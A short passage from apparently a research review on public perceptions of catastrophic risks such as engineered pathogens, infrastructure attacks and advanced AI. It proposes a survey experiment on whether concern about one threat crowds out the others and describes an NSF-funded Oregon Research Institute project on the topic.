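None of these studies shows whether attention to one of the three threats, engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure or advanced AI, reduces concern about the other two. The pandemic research compared Covid-19 mostly with climate change, and Hoes and Gilardi compared one kind of AI risk with another. To test this directly, researchers could ask people about all three threats, show some of them news about one, and then ask again, preferably by having people divide a fixed budget among the three.

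The US National Science Foundation is funding a project at the Oregon Research Institute from May 2025 to April 2028, according to ORI's *The End of the World*. The researchers plan national surveys and experiments on how Americans see catastrophic risks, including AI, very deadly pandemics and biological weapons, and whether they think acting on such risks justifies doing less about other global problems. The examples ORI lists do not include attacks on water or power systems.
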